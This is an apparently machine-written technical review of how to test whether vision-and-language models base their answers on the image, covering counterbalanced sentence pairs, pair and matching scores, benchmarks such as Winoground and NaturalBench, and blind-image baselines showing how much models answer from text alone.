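# Testing whether vision-and-language models answer from the image: salience, recognisability and language priors as rival explanations

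## What a correct answer can show, and three other ways to get it

A vision-and-language model is a neural network that takes in both pictures and text. People use these models to search photo collections and to answer questions about images, from holiday snapshots to X-rays. Researchers compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. They usually read a high score as a sign of grounding, the ability to base an answer on the part of the image that the words refer to, including how the things in it relate to each other.

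A correct answer is weaker evidence of grounding than it seems. A model can choose the right caption because that caption describes the largest or most easily recognised thing in the image, or because it is the likelier sentence. Telling these cases apart requires measuring tools and care about what conclusions each measurement supports.

### Models that score and models that answer

Some models take an image and a sentence and return a score for how well they match. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) introduced one such model, CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into a vector (a long list of numbers), and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Training on 400 million image-text pairs moved each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from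 those of other captions. CLIP compares the image and the sentence only through these final vectors, so no step inside it ties a particular word to a particular region of the image.

Tan and Bansal (2019), in *LXMERT*, combined the two inputs much earlier in processing. Their model receives a picture as 36 objects, each with a position and 2,048 numbers describing its appearance, and its layers pass information back and forth between objects and words. Half of the time during training, they replaced the sentence with one from another picture, and a classifier learned to tell matches from mismatches. The classifier's output serves as the score.

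The matching score s(I,S) is the number a model assigns to how well sentence S describes image I. If S₁ is true of the image and S₂ is false, the margin is s(I,S₁) − s(I,S₂). A positive margin means the model chose correctly, and its size measures how decisive the choice was.

The multimodal models that most people now use, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, write out an answer instead of producing a matching score. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) set the pattern with visual question answering, in which a model takes an image and a free-form question and answers in ordinary language. Where a developer exposes the probabilities of the possible answers, the logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's can serve as a margin, as it does in *Beyond Correct Answers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

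The measurements also need a few tools from outside the model. A bounding box is an upright rectangle drawn tightly round an object, which gives its size and position. An object detector is a program that draws these boxes and labels them. Faster R-CNN, a common detector, places candidate boxes of many sizes and shapes over the image, scores each for whether it contains an object, and adjusts its edges, as *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) explains. A further stage labels the contents. The detector gives each label a confidence from 0 to 1. The Pearson correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 (one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (both rise together). It does not show whether either quantity causes the other.

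### One picture, two sentences

For *Do Vision-and-Language Transformers Learn Grounded Predicate-Noun Dependencies?*, Nikolaus, Salin and colleagues (2022) built a test set of scenes such as a man in a hat standing beside a woman in glasses. The model must choose between "A man is wearing a hat" and "A man is wearing glasses". The sentences form a minimal pair, differing in one element. The woman's glasses are a visual distractor, something in the image that matches part of the false sentence. A model that only checks whether the named things are present will find a man, a hat and glasses, and so accept both sentences.

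A model that grounds its answer in the image works out who is wearing what. Ma and colleagues call this visual binding, which means assigning an object in the image to each open position in a claim such as "x wears y". In the photograph, "x wears glasses" is true if x is the woman and false if x is the man. A model that recognises every person and object still has to make this assignment.

Suppose instead that the man stands in front and fills half the frame, with the woman small at the edge. If the model's summary of the picture consists mostly of its largest figure, "man" and "hat" have a lot of weight in it, "glasses" has little, and the model picks the true sentence. This is an effect of object salience, which is how much an object stands out, usually because of its size and closeness to the centre. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) suggests how this could happen. The study broke CLIP's image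 vector down into a weighted list of concepts. With a dog in the middle of the picture, "dog" ranked among the heavily weighted concepts; with the dog at the edge, it dropped out. These results come from individual pictures, so they are better evidence of how the effect can arise than of how often it does.

Or suppose the hat is broad and dark against the sky while the glasses are rimless. A model that adds up how clearly it detects each named thing will score man-plus-hat above man-plus-glasses. Its answer then comes from concept recognisability, the ease with which a named thing can be identified.

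The last possibility is that the model answers correctly without using the image. Captions in the training data may pair men with hats more often than with glasses, and the model may then favour the hat sentence for any image, even a blank one. This preference, which doesn't depend on the image, is called a language prior. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a sentence is under a language model, quantifies it.

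All four routes give the same answer on this photograph, but their answers differ when the scene changes. The table compares four imaginary models, each using only one route.

| Scene | Grounding | Larger figure | Easier object | Commoner sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in front, clear hat; woman behind, faint glasses | right | right | right | right |
| Woman in front; man small behind, hat still the clearer object | right | wrong | right | right |
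| Man in front, hat in shadow; woman behind, thick-framed glasses | right | right | wrong | right |
| Man in front wears thick-framed glasses; woman behind wears a hat in shadow | right | right | right | wrong |

Real photographs are less obliging. A man who fills the frame usually has a hat that is easy to see, so size and recognisability travel together. Real models are less tidy too, and probably mix their routes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, write the mixture down. Leaving out the worked examples that they add to the prompt, and using h for a way of solving the task, the probability of answer A to question Q about image I is

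$$p(A \mid I,Q) = \sum_h p(A \mid I,Q,h)\; p(h \mid I,Q).$$

Their own example is a picture of a peacock with three legs. Asked how many legs are visible, models often answer "2", the usual number for a bird. On an ordinary peacock, counting and recalling both give 2. Bayes' rule makes the consequence exact:

$$\frac{p(\text{grounding} \mid \text{correct})}{p(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{correct})} = \frac{p(\text{correct} \mid \text{grounding})}{p(\text{correct} \mid \text{shortcut})} \times \frac{p(\text{grounding})}{p(\text{shortcut})}.$$

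When both ways of answering are sure to succeed, the middle fraction equals 1 and a correct answer doesn't change the odds, even if the test is repeated on a thousand ordinary peacocks. The shortcut almost never succeeds on the three-legged bird, so a single correct answer there changes the odds a lot.

### Flaws in the benchmark and facts about the model

It is easy to slide from "this benchmark has a shortcut" to "this model takes it". Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”*, keep to the benchmark side. They define a non-visual shortcut by its effect: a pattern counts if it makes the image redundant in a task meant to measure visual understanding. Where the pattern came from is irrelevant. Asked the height of a refrigerator in a photograph, a model can recall that most refrigerators stand 150 to 180 cm tall and score well without measuring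 anything. The knowledge is perfectly sound, and the item has still failed as a test of vision. Brown and colleagues call this an evaluation failure, and distinguish it from a training failure, in which biased training data keep a model from learning robust features. By the same reasoning, a benchmark in which the man always stands in front has a flaw even if every model ever run on it grounds its answers flawlessly. (That particular flaw lies in the pictures, so it falls outside Brown and colleagues' definition.)

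The best evidence that a dataset can contain a shortcut without a model relying on it comes from text. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) studied a task in which a model reads a premise and judges whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or neither. A model that saw only the hypothesis reached 70% accuracy on a standard dataset, against 91% with both sentences, so the dataset had a shortcut. They then picked items that a model could get right from the hypothesis alone, or from simple word patterns, and rewrote the premises so that the correct label changed. A model relying on the hypothesis would have kept its old answer. The model that saw both sentences got between 76% and 90% of the rewritten items right in five of the six kinds of label change. In the sixth, from "neither"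 to "follows", it got only 42% right, so the shortcut still had some effect. Overall, though, the results support the paper's claim that a strong result from part of the input shows only that a model could ignore the rest.

Vision-and-language models with similar accuracy can behave very differently when given a blank image. In *To See or To Please* (2026), Molmo2-4B answered 71.3% of questions correctly and LLaVA-NeXT-7B 68.1%. With a blank image, the rate of shortcut answers was 99.4% for Molmo2-4B and 14.2% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

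A model that takes a shortcut may still be able to answer from the image. Wang and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt of Qwen3-VL 235B, a large open model, without retraining it. Accuracy rose by 27.2 percentage points on pictures that contradict the usual answer and by only 2.9 on pictures that agree with it. If the examples had only taught the answer format, both groups should have gained about equally. The model could already see the bird's third leg, but had been answering from its expectation that birds have two. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the contradictory pictures, so the finding is limited to the larger models.

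A benchmark can contain a shortcut even if every text-only model fails it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by planting trivial patterns in a text dataset that were visible only in the full input. Models given only part of the input failed, but a model given all of it could score perfectly by following the planted pattern. Salience and recognisability are shortcuts of this kind. Both depend on the picture, so a blind test, which runs the benchmark without the image, cannot detect them.

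### Confounds and preconditions

A confound is a property of the test items that could produce correct answers without the ability under test, whereas a precondition is something the ability requires. Recognisability can be either, so it is the hardest of the three factors to interpret.

A model must recognise a hat before it can relate the hat to a man. If the hat is in deep shadow, even a model with faultless grounding will lose some of its margin, just as a person would be less certain. A positive correlation between margin and recognisability is therefore not a fault in itself. The visibility of the *woman's* glasses is a better test, because the thickness of her frames has no bearing on what the man is wearing. If thicker frames on her face raise the score of "A man is wearing glasses", the model is wrongly counting her glasses as evidence about him.

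Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks and warned that unmeasured subtasks can confound a score. They recommend testing the subtask separately and allowing for the result. Nikolaus and colleagues did so by cropping each picture to the person in the true sentence. This usually removes the woman from the frame, so a model only has to recognise the hat. The gap between scores on cropped and full pictures gives an estimate of how much having to relate the hat to the right person lowers the score.

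Size is also partly a requirement for grounding, since nobody can ground a sentence in a figure three pixels high. Above that limit, being larger doesn't make a figure the man in the sentence. Grounding doesn't depend on the language prior at all. Knowing what men usually wear may help with a blurred photograph in daily life, but in a test of vision it can only make the score harder to interpret.

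### From language priors to current models

The first large visual question answering dataset, which Agrawal and colleagues released in 2015, held about 760,000 questions on 250,000 images. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed how often the answers could be guessed from the wording of the question. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. This happened because people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures, and they rarely asked about an object such as a clock tower unless the picture showed one.

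To balance the dataset, workers looked at 24 similar images for each question and picked one with a different answer. A program that reads only the question gives both images the same answer, so it must get at least one wrong. The winner of the 2016 challenge was trained on the old data, and its accuracy fell from 60.36% on the old test images to 54.22% on the balanced set. After training on the full balanced data, it reached 59.14%. The fall is probably due to both lost shortcuts and harder images, because the workers chose from close lookalikes.

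By 2019, researchers were worried about more than language priors. In *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan (2019) called for tests of whether a system is "right for the right reasons". They compared existing systems to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its handler's signals. One of their examples is the reverse of a language prior, because the system succeeds without the language. The task is to find the object that a phrase describes, and a system that never received the phrase still proposed correct boxes for over 86% of the phrases. Nikolaus and colleagues later checked salience, recognisability and language priors together on a single dataset.

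Larger models have not solved the problem. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks without the images, although *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) notes that such raw ratios include lucky guesses. Other benchmarks are harder to answer without images. On the one in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the best model's score drops from 53.6% to 6.6%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that models still ignore images because, where questions largely give away their answers, a model that does so performs almost as well on the standard training objective as one that uses the image. More data of the same kind will not change this. Across that study's ten subject areas, the accuracy gained from having the image ranged from 0.012 to 0.773.

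### The order of work

The first step is to design items that separate the routes, because no later analysis can do so if the routes lead to the same answer on every item. For the hat and the glasses, this means finding a second photograph in which the man wears the glasses and someone else wears the hat, so that each sentence is correct once. The next step is to test the model without the image. Any accuracy that remains above chance must come from the text, and this is the easiest stage at which to discover it.

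The tester can then measure the three factors for every item: how plausible each sentence is, how large and central each person is, and how confidently a detector finds the hat and the glasses. The next step is to correlate the margin with the difference between the true and the false sentence on each factor. A clear correlation suggests that a factor affects the margin but doesn't establish it, because the factors can vary together. A man who is larger in the image, for example, tends to have a larger hat, which is easier to detect. To find out which factors affect the margin, the tester can alter the image, by painting out the hat or by enlarging the woman without changing anyone's clothing, and score the same two sentences again.

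## Designing image and sentence pairs that a shortcut cannot pass

With a second photograph, in which the man wears the glasses and someone else wears the hat, a model that always prefers the same sentence will get one of the two photographs wrong. Such photographs are rare, and finding them is much of the work of building a test like this.

### From annotated photographs to matched pairs

Nikolaus and colleagues started from Open Images, a public collection in which annotators labelled objects, drew bounding boxes around them and recorded relationships such as "woman sits" and "man wears glasses". They kept labels that occurred at least 100 times and merged near-synonyms, so that sunglasses and goggles count as glasses. A program then searched for images that contained a visual distractor. All the subject nouns refer to people, because Open Images has too few suitable annotations of anything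 else that performs actions.

The program also required each box to cover at least 20% of the image's width and 20% of its height, and neither box could be more than twice the size of the other. The first limit keeps everyone large enough to make out. The second reduces the difference in salience but doesn't remove it, because a man can still take up nearly twice as much of the picture as the woman, and no rule limits how much closer to the centre he stands.

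Each item is a triplet of an image, a true sentence and a false one. A triplet remained a candidate only if it had a partner with the same two sentences but a different image, which made the false sentence true and the true one false. The two triplets form a counterbalanced pair.

The researchers made the final selection by eye because the annotations in Open Images have gaps. If a picture showed a woman sitting but no label recorded it, the true sentence "A woman is sitting" could enter the dataset as false. The sentences followed a template with an indefinite article and the present progressive, as in "A man is holding a camera". To check whether this wording mattered, the researchers reran the test with sentences like "The man holds a camera". The scores of six of the seven models changed by no more than two percentage points, but ViLT's fell from 40% to 34%.

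The finished set has 2,584 triplets, which make 1,292 pairs. In 1,486 triplets the false sentence has the wrong predicate (the part that describes what the person is doing or wearing), and in 1,098 it has the wrong noun. One annotator judged a random 500 triplets and got all of them right. Although only one person was tested, this result makes it unlikely that more than about 1% of the items have an unclear or mistaken answer.

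### What counterbalancing cancels

Take a counterbalanced pair with images I₁ and I₂, where S₁ is true of the first and S₂ of the second, and write m₁ and m₂ for the margins on the two items. The pair's score is

$$f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_1 > 0 \text{ and } m_2 > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The average of f over all pairs is the pair accuracy.

To see what this achieves, split the matching score into a part that depends on the image and a fixed preference for the sentence, so that s(I,S) = g(I,S) + b(S). Write β for the difference between the two preferences, b(S₁) − b(S₂). The margins on the two items are then

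$$m_1 = g(I_1,S_1) - g(I_1,S_2) + \beta, \qquad m_2 = g(I_2,S_2) - g(I_2,S_1) - \beta.$$

The preference raises one margin and lowers the other by the same amount. If the image contributes nothing, the margins are β and −β, so the model gets exactly one item right in every pair. It scores 50% on single items and 0% on pairs.

The preference still affects the result when the image does contribute. Suppose the image gives the true sentence an advantage of 2 on both items. With β = 1, the margins are 3 and 1, and the model passes. With β = 3, they are 5 and −1, and the model fails even though the image favours the true sentence on both items. Counterbalancing stops a model from earning credit through a preference, but a model with a stronger preference needs stronger visual evidence to pass.

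Guessing independently on each item gives a pair accuracy of 25%, since each guess has a one-in-two chance of being right. A model that always picks the same sentence scores 0%. A model that ignores the image but chooses inconsistently scores between the two. For example, if it picks one sentence of each pair 72% of the time and the other 28%, it gets both items right with probability 0.72 × 0.28, or about 20%.

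CLIP also scores 20% on this dataset, below the 25% expected from a model with no ability and no preference. It gets roughly 258 pairs right, while independent guessing would average 323 with a standard deviation of about 16, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference. Nikolaus and colleagues also tried ten versions of CLIP that differed in image network or training data, and all scored between 17% and 21%. CLIP's low score may therefore reflect a bias towards particular sentences as well as an inability to relate the hat to the man.

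Pair accuracy alone cannot show why a model fails, but a fuller report of the same results could help. The inconsistent model above gets both items in a pair wrong exactly as often as it gets both right. A model that draws some correct information from the image should get both right more often than both wrong, even if its preference leads it to get one right and one wrong in most pairs. A benchmark builder can publish the share of pairs with both items right and the share with both wrong without running more tests.

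Salience and recognisability are inside g, the part that depends on the image, so counterbalancing does not cancel them. If the larger figure is the correct one in a share p of the items, and the two halves of a pair are independent, a model that always picks the sentence about the larger figure passes p² of the pairs. That is 25% when p is 0.5, but 49% when p is 0.7. Size can be counterbalanced too, by choosing images so that the correct person is the larger figure in one image of each pair and the smaller in the other. A size-only model would then score 0%, as a text-only model does. This requires even rarer photographs, and Nikolaus and colleagues instead limited the figures' sizes and looked for correlations afterwards.

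### Recognising the hat and relating it to the man

The seven models they tested came out between 2019 and 2021, so the figures below describe the models available in 2022, not current ones. "Cropped" refers to the control task, which shows the model only the person in the true sentence.

| Model | Full image | Cropped image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| UNITER | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
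| ViLT | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Oscar | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| VinVL | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| ViLBERT | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| CLIP | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Independent guessing | 0.25 | 0.25 | |

VinVL does better than any other model on the cropped pictures but comes fifth on the full image. It evidently has more trouble working out whose hats they are than seeing them. It had seen most of the test images in training, but that doesn't seem to have helped, since Oscar, which has the same architecture, scored about the same. Even on the cropped pictures, where the models don't have to relate one thing to another, they fail on between a quarter and two-fifths of the pairs.

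Results from models that other researchers had retrained under identical conditions, on captions collected from the web, suggest that the crop separates two abilities. With retraining, UNITER's cropped score barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.63, while its full-image score dropped from 0.54 to 0.24. LXMERT's full-image score dropped from 0.57 to 0.20, though its cropped score also fell, to 0.56. Nikolaus and colleagues suggest that the original versions had benefited from more descriptive captions and more detailed training tasks (answering questions about images for LXMERT and matching words to image regions for UNITER).

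The crop is an imperfect control. If the man and the woman stand close together, their boxes overlap and part of her may remain in the picture. A tight crop of one person is also framed differently from the photographs in the training data, which may lower the cropped score. Cropping makes the man the largest and most central thing in the picture, so the difference between the columns includes any effect of salience as well as the effect of having to relate things. Whoever crops the image must also know the right answer, so the method is only useful for diagnosis.

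A recent alternative leaves the image unchanged and splits the caption into separate claims. In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) compared a model's performance on the whole caption with its performance on these claims. For "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room", the claims include that there is a sofa and that it is dark brown. To make each false version, they changed one element, such as "sofa" to "chair", in both the whole caption and the corresponding claim. Across 87,000 pairs and several models, including a recent one built on Qwen3-VL, combining the claims consistently lowered performance, but this explained only some of the failures. Performance also depended on the number of elements of the same kind, with models recognising attributes less reliably when the caption contained more attributes.

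This design avoids the odd framing of a crop, but it has two weaknesses. The replacement word always names something absent from the image's annotations, so there is no visual distractor, and a model that only detects which things are present can pass. The two conditions also differ in how easy they are to pass by guessing. With five elements, a random scorer ranks the whole caption above its five false versions one time in six, but wins all five separate comparisons only one time in 32. For weak models, the measured drop in accuracy from combining claims is therefore probably too small.

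### Other ways of pairing

VQA v2, the balanced dataset by Goyal and colleagues, keeps the question and changes the picture. A program that reads only the questions scored 48.2% on the old data and still scored 43.0% on the balanced data after training on it. By comparison, always giving the most common answer scores only 24.0%.

Shortcuts can still earn marks on VQA v2, partly because it scores each question separately. A program that gives the same answer to both pictures can collect half the marks from every pair, whereas it would get none under pair accuracy. Many questions also have no partner. For 22% of questions, the workers could not find a suitable picture among the 24 on offer, sometimes because the object was small and sometimes because the required picture hardly exists, as with a banana that isn't yellow. Guessing works best on those questions. In about 9% of cases, the new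 picture had the same answer as the old one. VQA v2 also doesn't require visual distractors, so spotting a clock tower is enough to answer a question about whether there is one.

Using the same words in both sentences supplies the distractors automatically. In *Winoground*, Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had four experts write 400 examples, each with two images and two captions such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model that only checks for mugs and grass cannot tell which caption fits which image. The dataset's text score is the same as pair accuracy. For the image score, the model must instead pick the right image for each caption. The group score requires the model to get both tasks right.

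Chance is 25% for the text score and for the image score. It is 16.7% for the group score, because both correct combinations must outscore both wrong ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orderings of the four combinations. People reached a group score of 85.5%. The best of the models tested in 2022 reached 14.5%, and CLIP reached 8.0%.

Unlike pair accuracy, the image score detects a bias towards one *image* whatever the caption. This seems to happen when the images are very similar. Most of the models had a group score of 0% on examples where both images came from the same series of photographs.

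Winoground's paired captions use identical words, but when Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) examined all 400 items in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, they found only 171 with no complication besides the intended one. In 38 items, something essential was tiny, blurred or hidden in the background, and CLIP's image and group scores on these were zero. Other items have bizarre pictures or awkward captions ("the water rests below the sail"), or need outside knowledge, such as which of two animals is cold-blooded. In some, at least one caption fits both images or does not quite fit either, so even a perfect judge who saw one image and one caption at a time could fail. The 171 items without these complications were still difficult for the models.

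These complications may explain why LXMERT, the best model on the predicate-noun pairs at 57%, has a text score of only 19.25% on Winoground, below chance. Diwan and colleagues tested whether it could find the matching image for each caption among all 800, most of them unrelated to the caption. It ranked the right image first 5.9% of the time, against 32.9% for CLIP. LXMERT had trained on only about 180,000 different images. If a model cannot even roughly match Winoground's unusual pictures to their captions, its Winoground score cannot show whether it can relate the things in them.

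*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the crossed design to models that write answers. Each group has two images and two questions, and changing either the image or the question changes the answer. The images are pairs of captioned photographs that CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, matched to each other's captions. ChatGPT then wrote the questions, and human annotators removed the bad ones. A version of GPT-3.5 that saw no images did no better than chance, even after training on half of the data.

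A model gets a point for question accuracy if it answers a question correctly for both images, and a point for group accuracy if it answers all four combinations of question and image correctly. The four answers are separate, so random guessing would get one group in 16 right, or 6.3%. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, answered 86.1% of single questions correctly, but only 73.4% of questions for both images and 55.1% of whole groups. People got 92.1% of the groups right. Choosing pictures that CLIP confuses makes the test hard but does not explain the difficulty. A single item can involve up to eight skills, and the design has no rule on size, visibility or distractors.

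### Do strict scores hide ability?

A strict score fails a model for one bad comparison in a group, however well it does on the rest. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that this systematically understates what models can do. They propose a matching score, which asks only whether the correct pairing has the higher total:

$$s(I_1,S_1) + s(I_2,S_2) > s(I_1,S_2) + s(I_2,S_1).$$

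This is the same as requiring m₁ + m₂ > 0, so β cancels. The earlier model with margins of 5 and −1 fails on pair accuracy but passes this test. A preference for one image also cancels.

On Winoground, SigLIP-B16, a small CLIP-style model, goes from 10.25% to 67%. But a random scorer also gains, from 16.7% to 50%, because there are only two possible pairings. The last two columns of the table rescale each score so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

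| Model | Group score (%) | Matching score (%) | Group, rescaled | Matching, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 | 60.00 | −0.11 | 0.20 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 | 67.00 | −0.08 | 0.34 |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.00 | 69.50 | −0.04 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 91.38 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

The claim is partly right. With 400 examples, even CLIP's 60% is about four standard deviations above chance, so its scores contain correct information that the group score misses. But the amount is modest, far less than a jump from 7% to 60% suggests.

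Zhu and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1 beats people, with 91.38% against 85.5%, but its figure is a matching score and the human figure is a group score. Rescaled for chance, both are 0.83. Any example that passes the group score also passes the matching score, so people would score at least 85.5% on matching.

Their retraining experiments provide further support for hidden ability. They trained a model on the pairings it was most confident about, without giving it the correct answers, then repeated the process with a lower threshold. SigLIP-B16 rose from 67% to 72.5%. Accuracy also improved on tests with one image and several captions, where the matching score and the strict score are identical, so the choice of measure can't explain the improvement.

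*NaturalBench* contains a similar result. If GPT-4o has to give different answers for the two images, its question accuracy rises from 65.0% to 94.0%. Chance accuracy also rises, from 25% to 50%, but that does not explain most of the gain. GPT-4o usually assigns "yes" a higher probability for the right image than for the wrong one, but often still gives the same answer for both. The paper acknowledges that requiring different answers changes the task, since a model normally has to answer one question about one image.

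That concession applies equally to the matching score. Someone who asks what the man in a photograph is wearing does not supply a second photograph with the clothes exchanged. A model that says "hat" in both cases is wrong about one of them, whatever its internal scores are. The matching score can also pass a model that uses a visual shortcut. A model that follows size might have a margin of 3 where the man is large and −1 where he is small, and it would pass. Pair accuracy is therefore the better measure of whether answers rest on the image. The matching score is useful for finding out why a model fails, but only where the developer exposes probabilities. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 did not provide them at the time.

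*Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) narrows the dispute further by correcting for interference from content that the two halves of a pair share. The correction raised the group scores of five CLIP-type models on Winoground by 21 to 27 points. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the group score rose from 9% to 31%, matching its unchanged text score, because the correction fixed the failures to pick the right image. In the remaining 69% of examples, the model still preferred the wrong caption for at least one of the images. The original group score therefore understated CLIP's ability, but pair accuracy on the same examples was barely above chance with or without the correction.

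### Paired results for newer models

GPT-4.1's group score of 69.75% on Winoground, without any correction, is nearly five times the best result of 2022. But recent models are uneven when the usual answer is wrong. *CDH-Bench* (2026) compares pictures that contradict common sense with pictures that agree with it. On questions with two possible answers, GPT-5.4 got 93.3% right for the ordinary pictures and 63.7% for the odd ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such drop, with 87.7% and 90.3%. On multiple-choice questions, however, it got 89.0% right for the ordinary pictures and 81.7% for the odd ones, which suggests that the preference for the usual answer depends partly on the question format.

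Separate accuracies like these also set limits on pair accuracy. If each odd picture has one ordinary partner, GPT-5.4 must have answered both questions correctly in 57% to 64% of pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 78% to 88%. GPT-5.4's average accuracy over all single questions is higher, at 78.5%.

Smaller open models can do far worse. *NormViz* (2026), a benchmark about cultural norms, reports group accuracy for 21 models. Molmo 2 8B scored 5.0% from the images alone and 30.1% when it also received a written description of each image. Like the crop, the description reduces the amount of visual processing the model has to do. Much of this model's difficulty was evidently in extracting the relevant facts from the image, although it still failed on most groups when the description supplied those facts.

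## Running the benchmark without the image

A model that ignores the image can do no better than guess on a benchmark scored by pair accuracy. Most benchmarks score each question separately, though, so their builders have to find out how many questions a model can answer from the text alone.

Researchers can use three tests, each of which tends to expose more of what can be answered from text alone than the one before. The simplest is to withhold the image from the model under test. The next is to put the questions to a text-only language model. The most thorough is to train a text-only model on some of the benchmark's questions and answers, then see how well it predicts the answers to the rest. CLIP gives no score without an image, so the equivalent check for models like it is to see which caption is the more likely sentence.

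### Withholding the image from the model under test

Asadi and colleagues ran this test on Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used three benchmarks covering academic subjects and video (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME), along with VQA-RAD for radiology, MicroVQA for microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM for medical exam questions. Each model answered every question twice with the same prompt, once with the image or video frames and once without. The models tended to describe images they had not been given. For example, when asked to estimate the size of a crowd in a missing photograph, Gemini 3 Pro answered 98. Asadi and colleagues named the mirage score after this tendency and defined it as a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them.

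The 70–80% of accuracy that the models kept is an average over the six benchmarks. The averages for single benchmarks ran from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top, and some individual results seem to have fallen below 60%. In a later step of the same study, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions (32%) correctly without images, compared with 68.8% with them. It therefore kept only 47% of its accuracy, and the images contributed more to its score than the text did. This conflicts with the paper's statement that the text contributed more in every case, unless the two sets of figures come from different runs.

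In *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on nine benchmarks and found that the effect of removing the image varied widely. On MMMU, a collection of college-level exam questions, average accuracy was 46.5% with the image and 42.7% without. All three models from the InternVL3.5 family did better on MMMU without the image. On RefCOCO, where the task is to describe the part of a photograph inside a red box, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 1.6%. Fu and colleagues also tried replacing the image with a plain white picture or random noise, which is useful when a model's interface requires an image.

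In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 pictures from 21 public benchmarks. On the original questions, six small open models scored between 40% and 69% with the picture and between 5% and 9% without it. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, which suggests that the models either had no options to choose from or often declined to answer. The difference matters because a model that declines may still be able to work out answers from the text of the question.

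### Silence, guessing and refusal

The wording of the prompt affects the blind score. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro without the images, first with no comment and then with a prompt that said the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt asked for a guess. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 subjects, higher in 5 and tied in 2, a split that chance would rarely produce.

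Their explanation is that the model has two ways of working and uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as though the image were there. The evidence for this is thin, because they tested one model and the request to guess also asked it to write out its reasons, which alone could have changed the answers. Whether or not this explanation is right, benchmark builders often screen questions by asking a model to guess, and this probably lets through some questions that can be answered without the image. The builders of MicroVQA screened theirs this way, yet GPT-5.1 answered 44% of them correctly without images, against 20% expected from guessing among five options.

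Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without the image on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The prompts in the main experiment named the benchmark, so some of the models' success may have been due to that benchmark, or similar ones, appearing in their training data.

Several recent models tend instead to report that the image is missing and decline to answer. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, wrote 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra and microscope images. They removed or revised any they found answerable from the text alone, then tested 28 models. The table gives results for some of the newest models as percentages of all questions.

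| Model | Correct with image | Correct without image | Declined because the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9 | 31.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2 | 19.2 | 48.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2 | 24.5 | 8.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0 | 12.8 | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6 | 20.9 | 3.0 |

Gemini 4 Argon correctly answered almost a third of the questions without the images, even though experts had screened the questions. GPT-6 Astra seems to get much less from the text, but its score of 19.9% counts refusals as wrong answers. Astra was right on about 38% of the questions it attempted, compared with 32% for Argon. It probably declined the questions that were hardest to guess, so 38% likely overstates what it could do on the full set, while 19.9% is a lower bound.

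When a model declines to answer because the image is missing, it does what users would want but hides the benchmark's flaws. A tester can avoid this by omitting the image without telling the model, then asking for a guess only on the questions it declined. Each question still gets one answer, so lucky guesses don't accumulate over repeated attempts. The tester should report the number of refusals alongside the score.

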